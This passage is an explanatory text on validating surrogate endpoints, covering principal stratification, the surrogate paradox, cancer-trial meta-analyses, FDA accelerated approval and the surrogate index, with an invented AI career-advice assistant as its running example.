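That assumption matters even in a randomised trial. Randomisation balances the two groups as a whole, but not the confident people within them, because the assistant influenced who became confident. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state the general rule, crediting Rosenbaum (1984). Comparing people across the two groups who have the same observed value of a measure taken after treatment has no valid causal interpretation, unless that value is as good as random among people with the same treatment and background characteristics.

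In trial A, the assistant changed nobody's earnings, but it made many badly placed people confident. As a result, 64% of confident people were well placed with the assistant, compared with 80% without it. An analyst who adjusted for confidence would find that confident people earned £1,900 a year less with the assistant and unconfident people £400 less, and would wrongly conclude that the assistant lowered earnings.

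The same bias can make a useless surrogate look perfect. Suppose the assistant also helps well-placed people negotiate an extra £3,000 a year in pay, and costs badly placed people £120 a year in shifts they miss for job interviews. Neither effect works through confidence. The assistant raises average earnings by £1,440. But with or without it, confident people earn £37,600 on average and unconfident people earn £30,400, because the real gain exactly offsets the bias.

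All four of Prentice's criteria hold when judged by average earnings, and confidence explains 100% of the effect. If the developer then releases a version that is just as encouraging but gives no help with pay, confidence will rise as before and the "validated" surrogate will predict a gain of £1,440, but earnings will not change.

These figures were chosen to make the two errors cancel exactly, but partial cancellation doesn't require such a coincidence. An analyst who had recorded savings and skills at the start could have avoided the mistake by comparing well-placed people with each other, and would have found the £3,000 gain at every level of confidence. The danger comes from unrecorded confounders. A trial can ask about savings fairly easily, but it may miss ambition, family support or a job offer someone privately expects.

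### Principal stratification

Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed grouping people by both of their potential surrogate values, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, instead of by the one value researchers observe. If researchers record confidence as yes or no, there are four groups, or *principal strata*: people who would be confident either way, people who would be unconfident either way, people the assistant would make confident, and people it would make unconfident.

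A person's stratum doesn't depend on whether they actually get the assistant, so it can be treated like a characteristic they had at the start. Comparing people with and without the assistant within one stratum therefore gives a causal effect.

Frangakis and Rubin use these groups to state a requirement they call *causal necessity*, which is that a treatment can affect the target outcome only if it affects the surrogate. People whose surrogate would be the same either way should show no effect on the target outcome. In symbols, for every surrogate value s:

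P(T(1) | S(0) = S(1) = s) = P(T(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s)

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that a measure satisfying this equation is a *principal surrogate*. Frangakis and Rubin also wanted the surrogate to predict the target outcome well in a future study that records only the surrogate. *Hard, harder, hardest* adds that researchers should hope to see some effect on the target outcome in the other strata, where the treatment does change the surrogate.

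In the pay-negotiation example, if the assistant never makes anyone less confident, 160 of every 200 people would have the same confidence with or without it. The assistant still raises these people's earnings by about £1,600 on average. Confidence therefore fails the test of causal necessity, which requires the effect on their earnings to be zero.

Researchers never see both of a person's potential values. Of every 200 people given the assistant, 140 are confident. A hundred of them would have been confident anyway and 40 are confident because of the assistant, but researchers can't tell from the data who is in which group. They can estimate the sizes of the groups if they assume that the assistant never lowers confidence, though a candid assistant would violate that assumption by talking some people out of bad plans. Estimating the effects within each group requires further assumptions.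 Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, questioned the framework's conceptual basis and asked its users to clarify what it adds to estimating the effects they care about.

Causal necessity is also a weak guarantee. It rules out effects on people whose surrogate stays the same, but it doesn't restrict the effects on people whose surrogate changes, so even those whose surrogate improves could be harmed.

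### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, proved that three kinds of surrogate share this weakness: those that capture the treatment's effect in Prentice's sense, principal surrogates, and "strong" surrogates, through which the treatment's entire effect on the target outcome must pass. With any of the three, a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the target outcome, even when the surrogate has a positive effect on the target outcome. They named this the surrogate paradox. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, traces it to three sources.

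One is a direct effect, in which the treatment causes harm other than through the surrogate, as the antiarrhythmic drugs in CAST probably did.

Confounding can also produce the paradox if it makes a harmful surrogate look beneficial. Suppose that in trial A, confidence itself lowers people's earnings by £2,000 a year because they leave their jobs too soon. Without the assistant, confident people would still earn £5,200 more than unconfident people, since so many of them are well placed. But an assistant that raised the share of confident people by 20 percentage points would lower average earnings by £400.

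Even without a direct effect or confounding, the treatment may improve the surrogate for people whose outcomes depend little on it and worsen it for people whose outcomes depend on it a lot. For example, the surrogate might be how much effort people put into retraining. The advice might encourage the majority, who already have decent jobs and gain little from extra effort, but discourage a minority who have no qualifications and would benefit greatly.

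| Group | Share of people | Effect of the advice on the surrogate | Effect of one unit of the surrogate on the target outcome | Effect of the advice on the target outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent jobs | 80% | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| No qualifications | 20% | −1 | +10 | −10 |
| Average | | +0.6 | +2.8 | −1.2 |

The surrogate rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and the target outcome falls by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. An analyst who knew both average effects exactly would multiply them and forecast a gain of 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68. The mistake is to assume that the average of a product equals the product of the averages. If a is the effect of the advice on a person's surrogate and b is the effect of one unit of the surrogate on that person's target outcome, then:

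average of (a × b) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance measures whether the two effects tend to be large in the same people. Here it is −2.88, and adding it to the forecast gain of 1.68 gives a loss of 1.2.

This surrogate passes some demanding tests. It is a strong surrogate because all of the advice's effect goes through it. It also trivially satisfies causal necessity, because the advice changes it for everyone. An experiment that randomised people's effort directly would confirm that effort helps everyone, but the forecast would still be wrong.

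Researchers have worked out conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three, drawn from earlier work by Parast and colleagues:

- In each treatment group, people with higher surrogate values tend to have better target outcomes.
- The treatment raises the whole distribution of the surrogate. For any value s, at least as many people exceed s with the treatment as without it.
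- At each surrogate value, treated people do at least as well on the target outcome as untreated people.

The reasoning goes from the untreated group's outcomes to the treated group's in two steps. The first step gives the untreated group the treated group's higher surrogate values, which can't make outcomes worse because higher values go with better outcomes. The second step replaces the untreated group's outcomes at each surrogate value with the treated group's, which are at least as good. The treatment therefore can't be harmful overall.

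The table's example violates the second condition. If everyone starts with the same surrogate value, the share of people at or above that value falls from 100% to 80%, even though the average rises. A developer who looked at the whole distribution of confidence scores would therefore see a warning sign that doesn't show up in the average. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers other criteria that researchers can test with observed data.

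Checking all three conditions above requires data on the target outcome. Researchers can check them all for an old assistant whose trial has run for five years. For a new one, they can check only the second condition at three months and must assume the other two. The conditions also guarantee only that the treatment does no harm on average, but a developer choosing between two assistants needs to know how large the benefits are.

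Another approach is to look for people for whom the surrogate works. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* presents a procedure for finding combinations of background characteristics for which a surrogate is strong enough to use, and tests it on HbA1c as a surrogate for fasting blood sugar. In the retraining example, this procedure could help only if the trial had recorded people's qualifications.

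When the data can't settle the matter, researchers have to use what they know about the treatment. MacCormick and colleagues turn VanderWeele's three sources into questions, asking whether a direct harm, confounding or a mismatch between people is plausible. They would trust a surrogate more if the answer to each was "probably not". For confidence after a conversation with an assistant, all three seem quite possible. An assistant can steer people into debt, savings affect both confidence and earnings, and encouragement may raise confidence most in people who have little to gain from retraining. A developer could investigate the last two problems by recording savings, debts and qualifications before the conversation, but would still have to follow people for long enough to see a direct harm.

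## Testing a surrogate across many trials

A single trial can't show whether a surrogate would work for the next assistant. With results from many trials, researchers can check how well effects on the surrogate have predicted effects on the target outcome. Daniels and Hughes proposed one way to do this in 1997, and Buyse and colleagues proposed another in 2000. Weir and Taylor report that such methods are now widely used, particularly in cancer research.

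### From pairs of effects to a forecast

The analysis begins with each trial separately. Researchers compare its randomised groups to estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the target outcome. They then plot each trial as a point and fit a line through the points:

effect on target outcome = c + m × effect on surrogate + scatter

The slope m is the extra effect on the target outcome associated with one more unit of effect on the surrogate. The intercept c is the expected effect on the target outcome of a treatment that has no effect on the surrogate, so a nonzero value suggests that treatments help or harm in ways that bypass the surrogate. The true effects scatter around the line with standard deviation τ. In Daniels and Hughes's model, a surrogate that satisfies Prentice's criteria has c = 0 and m ≠ 0, and a perfect surrogate also has τ = 0.

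The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in target effects that the line accounts for. For the four invented assistants in the first section, the best-fitting line is flat, so R² is zero.

No trial measures its effects exactly, and ignoring this error can make a worthless surrogate look good. Suppose 20 trials test assistants that affect neither confidence nor earnings. By chance, one group in each trial will still contain slightly more people who are both confident and well paid. If confidence and earnings have a correlation of 0.8 among individuals, these chance differences will also have a correlation of about 0.8 across trials. A simple regression would then give a trial-level R² of about 0.64, entirely because of the individual-level association. Error in the surrogate effect alone flattens the regression line, which can make a good surrogate look worse.

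Researchers therefore try to subtract the estimation error before calculating R². Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, explain that the standard method for survival times often fails at this step because the software can't find a stable solution, and they offer a model that estimates everything at once. Some analysts settle for a regression that gives more precise trials more weight, as in *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer*. This reduces the influence of small, noisy trials but doesn't remove the errors that a trial's two estimates share.

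Researchers also report the *individual-level R²*, which measures how well a person's surrogate value predicts that person's outcome after adjusting for treatment and trial. For survival times, they often use Kendall's τ instead (unrelated to the τ above), which compares pairs of patients. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the patient in each pair who relapses later also dies later.

Confidence showed that a surrogate can have a strong individual-level association and no trial-level one. A surrogate can also have a weak individual-level association and a strong trial-level one. A single blood pressure reading is a poor predictor of whether a particular person will have a stroke, because many other things affect the risk, but those other influences largely average out when researchers compare thousands of people. A crude survey question could likewise predict one user's future poorly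 and still be useful for comparing assistants.

A single disappointing trial can't show whether a surrogate works. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) simulated cancer screening trials in which the number of advanced cancers was a valid surrogate for cancer deaths. The trials had a 76% chance of detecting the effect on advanced cancers but only a 37% chance of detecting the effect on deaths, so many would show a significant improvement in the surrogate alone. According to the paper, critics have drawn the wrong conclusion from this pattern in a large British trial of ovarian cancer screening.

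### The surrogate threshold effect

Even a line that fits the trials well gives uncertain forecasts, so a developer needs to know how large an effect on the surrogate must be before they can predict a non-zero effect on the target outcome. Burzykowski and Buyse called the smallest such effect the *surrogate threshold effect*.

Suppose many trials of assistants have measured people's progress towards their goals at three months and their life satisfaction at five years, both in standard deviations. The fitted line is:

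predicted effect on life satisfaction = −0.05 + 0.4 × effect on progress

Suppose also that the 95% prediction band extends 0.10 above and below this line. (Real bands widen for treatments unlike those already tested.) The lower edge of the band is −0.15 + 0.4 × the effect on progress, which reaches zero when the effect on progress is 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375.

| Effect on progress at three months | Predicted effect on life satisfaction | Prediction band |
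|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 |
| 0.375 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

An assistant that improves progress by 0.2 may well do good, but the surrogate can't show that it does. Because a new trial only estimates the effect on progress, a cautious developer would want the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.375.

Sofeu and Rondeau report two objections by Gail and colleagues to relying on R² alone. The first is that nobody knows what value below 1 is high enough. The second is that unless R² equals 1, the forecast stays uncertain however many people join the new trial, whereas a large enough trial can measure the target outcome itself to any precision. If the band of ±0.10 comes entirely from real scatter (a τ of about 0.05), recruiting ten million users won't narrow it.

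R² also depends on how much the past treatments varied in their effects on the surrogate. With the same regression line and the same scatter around it, R² is 0.80 if those effects have a standard deviation of 0.25 but 0.14 if the standard deviation is 0.05, even though the forecasts are equally accurate. Versions of one assistant may differ little, so a low R² among them could mean either that the surrogate is bad or that their effects on it varied too little.

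Cancer researchers calculate the threshold with hazard ratios, where a value below 1 means that the treatment delays the event. The threshold is the hazard ratio for tumour growth at which the upper end of the range predicted for the hazard ratio for death reaches 1. Researchers can predict longer survival only if a treatment's hazard ratio for tumour growth is below this threshold.

### Surrogates that held

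Blood pressure has some of the best evidence of any surrogate. Manyara and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 123 trials of drugs that lower blood pressure, with 613,815 participants. The more a trial's treatment lowered systolic pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure, major cardiovascular events and deaths, roughly in proportion. Antiarrhythmic drugs and HDL cholesterol never had this kind of evidence, which relates treatments' effects on the surrogate to their effects on outcomes.

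Disease-free survival, the time until a cancer returns or the patient dies, has performed well as a surrogate for overall survival in bowel cancer. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) reviewed 18 meta-analyses of 12 possible surrogates. Only disease-free survival consistently had high-quality evidence, with a median trial-level R² of 0.92. This makes sense for patients whose tumour has been surgically removed, since the cancer's return is often what eventually kills them.

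Disease-free survival also has a built-in advantage, because a death counts as an event in both the surrogate and the target outcome. After radiotherapy for prostate cancer, doctors watch for biochemical recurrence, a rise in a blood marker that suggests the cancer is back. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy* found a trial-level R² of 0.16 for time to recurrence when deaths from other causes didn't count as events, and 0.56 for recurrence-free survival, which counts deaths as well. Kendall's τ among patients was also higher for recurrence-free survival, at 0.59 to 0.69 compared with 0.23 to 0.41. Some of the improvement presumably comes from counting deaths in both the surrogate and the target outcome. Confidence at three months wouldn't have this advantage as a surrogate for earnings at five years, because it includes no part of those earnings.

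### How often cancer surrogates pass

Most surrogates do worse than these. The broadest count is still *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (2015), which collected 65 trial-level correlations with survival from published meta-analyses. Of these, 34 (52%) were low, at 0.7 or less, 16 (25%) were medium, and 15 (23%) were high, at 0.85 or more. Each meta-analysis used only a subset of the available trials.

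Newer analyses of particular cancers show a similar spread. The table also includes a result from *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026), which examined breast cancer trials. PFS2 usually means the time until the disease worsens on the next treatment after the one being tested.

| Cancer | Surrogate for overall survival | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|
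| Bowel | Disease-free survival | 0.92 (median) |
| Bowel, after it has spread | Progression-free survival | 0.55 (median) |
| Bowel, after it has spread | Tumour shrinkage | 0.33 (median) |
| Prostate, after radiotherapy | Survival free of biochemical recurrence | 0.56 (interval 0.29 to 0.84) |
| Prostate, after radiotherapy | Time to biochemical recurrence | 0.16 (interval 0 to 0.45) |
| Breast | PFS2 | 0.51 |

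The breast cancer paper calls its correlation of 0.71 strong, but that leaves about half of the variation in survival effects unexplained, and the correlation's confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 0.89. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which advises on the benefits of treatments, considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of that interval is at least 0.85, equivalent to an R² of 0.72.

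*Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* (Sugumar, Lie and colleagues, 2025) found no significant association between treatments' effects on complete response and their effects on survival. The slope was 0.37, with an interval from −0.98 to 1.71. The interval is too wide to rule out a useful relation, but the result does not support using complete response as a surrogate. The results in breast cancer were also poor.

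For many surrogates, nobody has published this analysis. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* describes a search covering more than three dozen non-cancer chronic diseases. The researchers found no meta-analysis of trials for 59% of the surrogates, and few of the rest had strong evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 37 surrogates in cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises on which treatments England's health service should pay for. The appraisals explicitly reported a measure of association for only six. One appraisal supported its surrogate partly by noting that patients with a complete response lived longer, which is an individual-level association.

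Trials that rely on surrogates also tend to report better results. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in leading medical journals, in which 62% of the trials with a surrogate as the main outcome reported a benefit, compared with 37% of those that measured an outcome patients care about directly. The estimated effects were also 28% to 48% larger in the surrogate trials. This suggests caution in assuming that an effect on a surrogate means an equally large effect on patients' lives. The gap doesn't measure the error in any one surrogate, because the trials tested different treatments.

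### Approving drugs before the surrogate is validated

Regulators often have to decide before this evidence exists. During the AIDS epidemic, patients were dying while trials ran, and in 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced *accelerated approval*. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the benefit doesn't appear.

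The FDA has since accepted surrogates far more widely. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) describes the agency's public list, which covers more than 100 combinations of disease, use and patient group. A surrogate can be listed without formal statistical validation. Weir and Taylor discuss a review of 194 cancer approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019, fewer than half of which used an accelerated pathway. The reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61% of the approvals, and a consistently high correlation for only 5%.

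The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that FDA officials used to say they normally required at least a meta-analysis of trials before using a surrogate for full approval. More recently they have said they consider a range of evidence, including biological mechanisms, though the antiarrhythmic drugs also had a plausible mechanism.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, each of which had at least five years to confirm its benefit. OncLive reported that 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. That figure may be too high, because some of those trials were still running and the researchers used whatever survival and quality-of-life data had been published. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), the FDA or the companies had withdrawn 22%,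 and trials for another 15% were unfinished after a median of 6.3 years.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, give more recent figures for 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 to regular approval, 16 had been withdrawn, and 23 were awaiting results. Randomised trials had shown longer survival for 27 of the 90. Of the 51 converted uses, 25 had evidence of longer survival, and the FDA converted the other 26 based on surrogates.

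Confirmatory trials often don't measure the target outcome. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 23 of 38 drugs, every confirmatory trial the FDA required had a surrogate as its main outcome. Quality of life matters as well as survival, but evidence on it is also thin. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant effect on survival. Only 35 reported results on quality of life, and 14 of those found a significant effect.

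### Whether early access is worth it

The case for accelerated approval is that patients also die waiting for drugs that would have helped them. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, reached patients sooner through this route and greatly improved their outcomes. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to the 90 uses gave older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, an extra 76,164 years of life. About 179,000 people received the drugs early, so the average gain was roughly five months each. Someone with advanced cancer and no other options may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug now to a proven one in four years.

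The gains were very uneven. Of the 90 uses, three in melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68% of the years gained, 41 added none, and four were associated with a loss. About 48% of patients received a drug for a use in which it did not extend survival. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, compared with the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. The cost per year gained ranged from about $26,000 in melanoma to $4.5 million in breast cancer.

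These estimates depend on the model's assumptions. Naci and colleagues assumed no gain wherever survival data were missing, which may understate the benefit. But when they couldn't tell which of several uses a patient's drug was for, they assumed it was for one that extended survival, which may overstate the benefit.

Much of the disagreement stems from how quickly the confirmatory trials finish. The confirmatory-trial paper found that drugs with a survival benefit took a median of 2.2 years to reach full approval, against 3.7 years for the others. In breast cancer, uses with a survival benefit kept their provisional status for an average of 16 months, and those without one kept it for 36 months. The scheme therefore gave patients longer early access to the less useful drugs. Naci and colleagues calculate that limiting early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial,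 would have lowered the cost to about $179,000 per year of life.

AACR reports that the time taken to withdraw a drug without a clinical benefit fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the 2013–2017 approvals, and Medical Xpress (2024) notes that Congress has given the FDA more power to act quickly. A developer who released an assistant on three-month data and promised a five-year follow-up would be copying the scheme without this safeguard, because the assistant would be replaced long before anyone could withdraw it.

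### Why validation covers one disease and one class of treatment

A line fitted across trials describes the treatments tested in those trials. Drugs in the same class share a mechanism and often side effects, so the relation between their effects on the surrogate and on the target outcome may be the same. That relation may differ for a drug that works differently, as it did for torcetrapib. Even for blood pressure, Manyara and colleagues note that the reductions in particular diseases varied between classes of drug. They also say drug trials don't establish that renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by damaging nerves around the kidneys, has the same benefits.

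A systematic review cited by Manyara and colleagues found that the trial-level validity of progression-free survival varied with the treatment, the site of the cancer and its stage. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) therefore argues for validating surrogates separately for each class of drug and each line of treatment (whether a therapy is the patient's first or a later one).

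This requirement can leave too few trials to analyse. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* (2023) noted that researchers had tried to validate surrogates for checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, but had not yet pooled individual patients' data. Adding older chemotherapy trials would supply more data points, but it would mean assuming that effects on the surrogate and effects on the final outcome are related in the same way for both kinds of drug. Some researchers instead divide one large trial by hospital and treat each hospital as a small trial. This can show whether one treatment's effects on the surrogate and the final outcome vary together across hospitals, but not what a different treatment would do.

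For assistants, it isn't obvious what counts as a class. Two versions might share most of their training yet differ in how readily they encourage people to leave their jobs. Even for the same assistant, a line fitted to career advice may be of little use for marriage advice. However many trials such a line needs, trials of loosely related products can't simply be pooled to reach that number.

### What a surrogate trial should report

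Readers can judge a surrogate only if researchers are open about using one. Manyara and colleagues developed an 11-item checklist, CONSORT-Surrogate, with ratings from 195 specialists and patient representatives. Under this checklist, researchers should say in the abstract that the main outcome is a surrogate and name the target outcome it replaces. They should explain why they used it, give the evidence that it is valid for this treatment and population or state that such evidence is lacking, and say whether the trial was large enough to detect an effect that would predict a real benefit. They should also discuss whether the trial was long enough to reveal harms and how they plan to verify the result.

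Another item covers whether the researchers told participants before enrollment that the trial would judge the treatment by a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues couldn't find a published trial report that did this well, so they adapted an example from a trial protocol.

In a companion checklist for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) urge researchers to consider recording the target outcome even when the trial is too small to measure the effect on it reliably. A five-year trial of an assistant with a few thousand participants might reveal little about that assistant, but it would add a data point that later developers need to test whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the target outcome.

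## The surrogate index: combining short-term measures to estimate a long-term effect

Validating a surrogate across trials requires many trials long enough to measure the target outcome, and no such collection exists for AI assistants. Economists have developed a method that needs only one short experiment, because it uses records of other people to estimate how early measures relate to later outcomes.

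Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed predicting the target outcome from several early measures and using the prediction as the surrogate. In the 2025 journal version, they revised the theory and ran a harder test. Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, list some early uses of the method, including estimates of how free tuition affected finishing college and how changes to Twitter affected how much people used it.

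### Two incomplete data sets

The method combines two samples, each of which lacks something the other has.

| Sample | Treatment | Surrogates | Background characteristics | Target outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Missing |
| Observational | Missing | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |

In the retraining example, the experimental sample is a trial of the assistant that has run for three months. The observational sample could be a long-running survey of people who were thinking about changing career. It would have recorded their plans, debts and confidence after three months and their earnings five years later. It doesn't need to have recorded who used an assistant.

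Both samples must contain the same measures, collected in the same way. This excludes some of the measures developers find easiest to collect, such as users' satisfaction with an assistant. A survey of people who never used an assistant can't include that measure, so an index fitted to the survey can't use it.

Athey and colleagues need three assumptions to connect the samples. As in the section on single trials, Z is the treatment, S the surrogates and T the target outcome. X stands for background characteristics, such as savings and qualifications.

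*Unconfoundedness* requires that, among people in the experiment with the same X, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Randomisation ensures this.

The *surrogacy assumption* is Prentice's fourth criterion, applied to all the surrogates together. Once we know a person's surrogates and background characteristics, the treatment tells us nothing more about their target outcome:

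P(T | S, X, Z) = P(T | S, X) in the experimental sample

The *comparability assumption* says that the surrogates and the target outcome are related in the same way in both samples:

P(T | S, X) in the experimental sample = P(T | S, X) in the observational sample

The observational sample must also include people like those in the experiment. If an assistant persuaded people to enrol on three courses at once and nobody in the survey had done that, the survey would have no data on what such people go on to earn. Athey and colleagues remark that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it.

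Researchers can check whether the two samples overlap, but they can't test the three assumptions with these data. Surrogacy concerns how Z relates to T among people with the same surrogates, and neither sample records both Z and T. Comparability concerns T in the experiment, where T is missing. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications, so any data from the two samples would be consistent with them, and that consistency is not evidence that they hold.

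### How to calculate the estimate

The *surrogate index* is the average target outcome among people in the observational sample who have given surrogate values and background characteristics:

h(s, x) = average of T among people with S = s and X = x

Researchers estimate the treatment effect in three steps:

1. Fit a model to the observational sample that predicts the target outcome from the surrogates and background characteristics.
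2. Use the model to fill in a predicted target outcome for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treatment group.

Any prediction method will do for the first step, including machine learning. With an ordinary linear regression and a randomised experiment, the estimate reduces to a sum:

estimate = γ₁ × α₁ + γ₂ × α₂ + …

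Here α₁ is the treatment's effect on the first surrogate, and γ₁ is that surrogate's regression coefficient, the difference in the target outcome associated with one more unit of the surrogate when the other variables stay the same.

Suppose the survey yields the coefficients in the table below and the trial of the assistant yields the averages. All the figures are invented.

| Surrogate at three months | Difference in yearly earnings at five years | Average without the assistant | Average with it | Contribution to the estimate |
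|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled on a course | +£3,000 | 20% | 24% | +£120 |
| Confidence, on a ten-point scale | +£400 per point | 6.0 | 6.5 | +£200 |
| New borrowing | −£200 per £1,000 | £500 | £800 | −£60 |
| Total | | | | +£260 |

If someone with a typical background who hasn't enrolled, has no confidence and hasn't borrowed would earn £31,000, the average prediction is £33,900 without the assistant and £34,160 with it. The difference is again £260. An analyst who looked at the surrogates separately would have to decide how much extra debt a gain in confidence was worth. The regression weights each surrogate by how well it predicts earnings.

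Athey and colleagues also describe a version based on matching, which illustrates the calculation. It pairs each person who had the assistant with a similar person in the trial who didn't. It then matches each of the two to a survey respondent with the same background and the same answers at three months. The difference between the two respondents' earnings five years later is the estimated effect for that pair, and the overall estimate averages these differences without using any trial participant's own later earnings.

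### Why several surrogates can work where one fails

A treatment often affects the target outcome in several ways. Athey and colleagues give the example of a school programme that raises wages by improving children's mathematics, language and social skills. No single measure would satisfy the surrogacy assumption, because it would miss the other two routes, but all three together could. Researchers don't have to measure every route directly. Athey and colleagues note in the 2019 version that mathematics scores could also stand in for science if the two were perfectly correlated.

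Using several measures also gives some protection against a treatment that improves one of them but not the long-term outcome. In another of their examples, people who click on an informative advertisement tend to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. But a clickbait advertisement attracts many clicks from people who have no interest in buying, so a forecast based on clicks alone would be far too high. A forecast that also used time spent on the seller's website would probably be closer.

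More measures don't guarantee success, because a confounder can defeat the method even when the treatment works entirely through the surrogates. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a compact example, which translates easily to job applications. Let Z be 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for people without it, and let U be ambition, which nobody measured. Suppose that:

applications = Z + U
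later earnings = applications + U

The assistant adds one unit of applications, which adds one unit of earnings. Among people without the assistant, applications equal ambition, so earnings are exactly twice applications. An analyst who learned the relation from those people would forecast a gain of two units, twice the actual gain. Someone who sent ten applications with the assistant's help is less ambitious than someone who sent ten unaided, and the analyst can't tell them apart from the survey.

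In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie describes a similar worry about wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Some women will always work, some never will, and some work only while an employer receives the subsidy. In ordinary records, women who work at 23 and 24 are mostly still working at 30, because they belong to the group that always works. The subsidy brings the third group into jobs at 23, and they may stop working when it ends. McKenzie would trust an index more if it used several rounds of data, including some collected after the treatment ended, and included measures such as wages and attitudes to future work as well as employment. For an assistant, this would mean asking people about their plans again some time after they stopped consulting it.

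### The test on a Californian job programme

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN (Greater Avenues for Independence), a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s, the research organisation MDRC randomly assigned people in several counties to the programme or to a control group. Later researchers followed them through unemployment insurance records for nine years (36 quarters), so the long-term effect is known.

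In the journal version, the experimental sample came from Riverside County, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. The analysts set aside Riverside's long-term outcomes. For the observational sample, they pooled 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and discarded the data on who had been in the programme. They tried to estimate the programme's nine-year effect in Riverside from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt.

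Over the nine years, the programme raised the share of quarters in which people worked by an average of 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2) and average earnings by $249 a quarter (standard error $83). The table compares two ways of forecasting these effects. One assumes that the average effect so far will last, which makes the early value of the target outcome an autosurrogate. The other is the surrogate index.

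| Quarters of data | Employment: effect so far | Employment: surrogate index | Earnings: effect so far | Earnings: surrogate index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | $122 | $42 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | $261 | $155 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | $327 | $239 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | $354 | $249 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | $322 | $241 |
| *Actual nine-year effect* | *6.4* | *6.4* | *$249* | *$249* |

The effect on employment over the first six quarters was almost twice the nine-year effect, because the programme's benefit later faded. The index was off by only 0.3 points for employment and came within $10 of the effect on earnings. Two alternative estimators, which reweight the observational sample instead of relying only on predictions, gave 6.3 and 6.5 points for employment and about $280 for earnings.

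The 2019 version lists its regression coefficients, which show how the index corrects for fading. The index in that version is fitted to Riverside's own programme group and uses only employment as a surrogate. The quarterly effects below are calculated from the cumulative averages in the journal version.

| Quarter | Effect on employment, in points | Coefficient | Contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
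| 1 | 4.9 | 0.062 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.036 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 0.072 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 0.054 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 0.113 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 12.7 | 0.217 | 2.76 |
| Total | | 0.554 | 6.72 |

The coefficients add up to 0.55, so the share of the nine years spent in work was about 55 percentage points higher for someone who had worked in all six quarters than for someone who had worked in none. The latest quarter has the largest coefficient because people still working after 18 months are the most likely to keep working.

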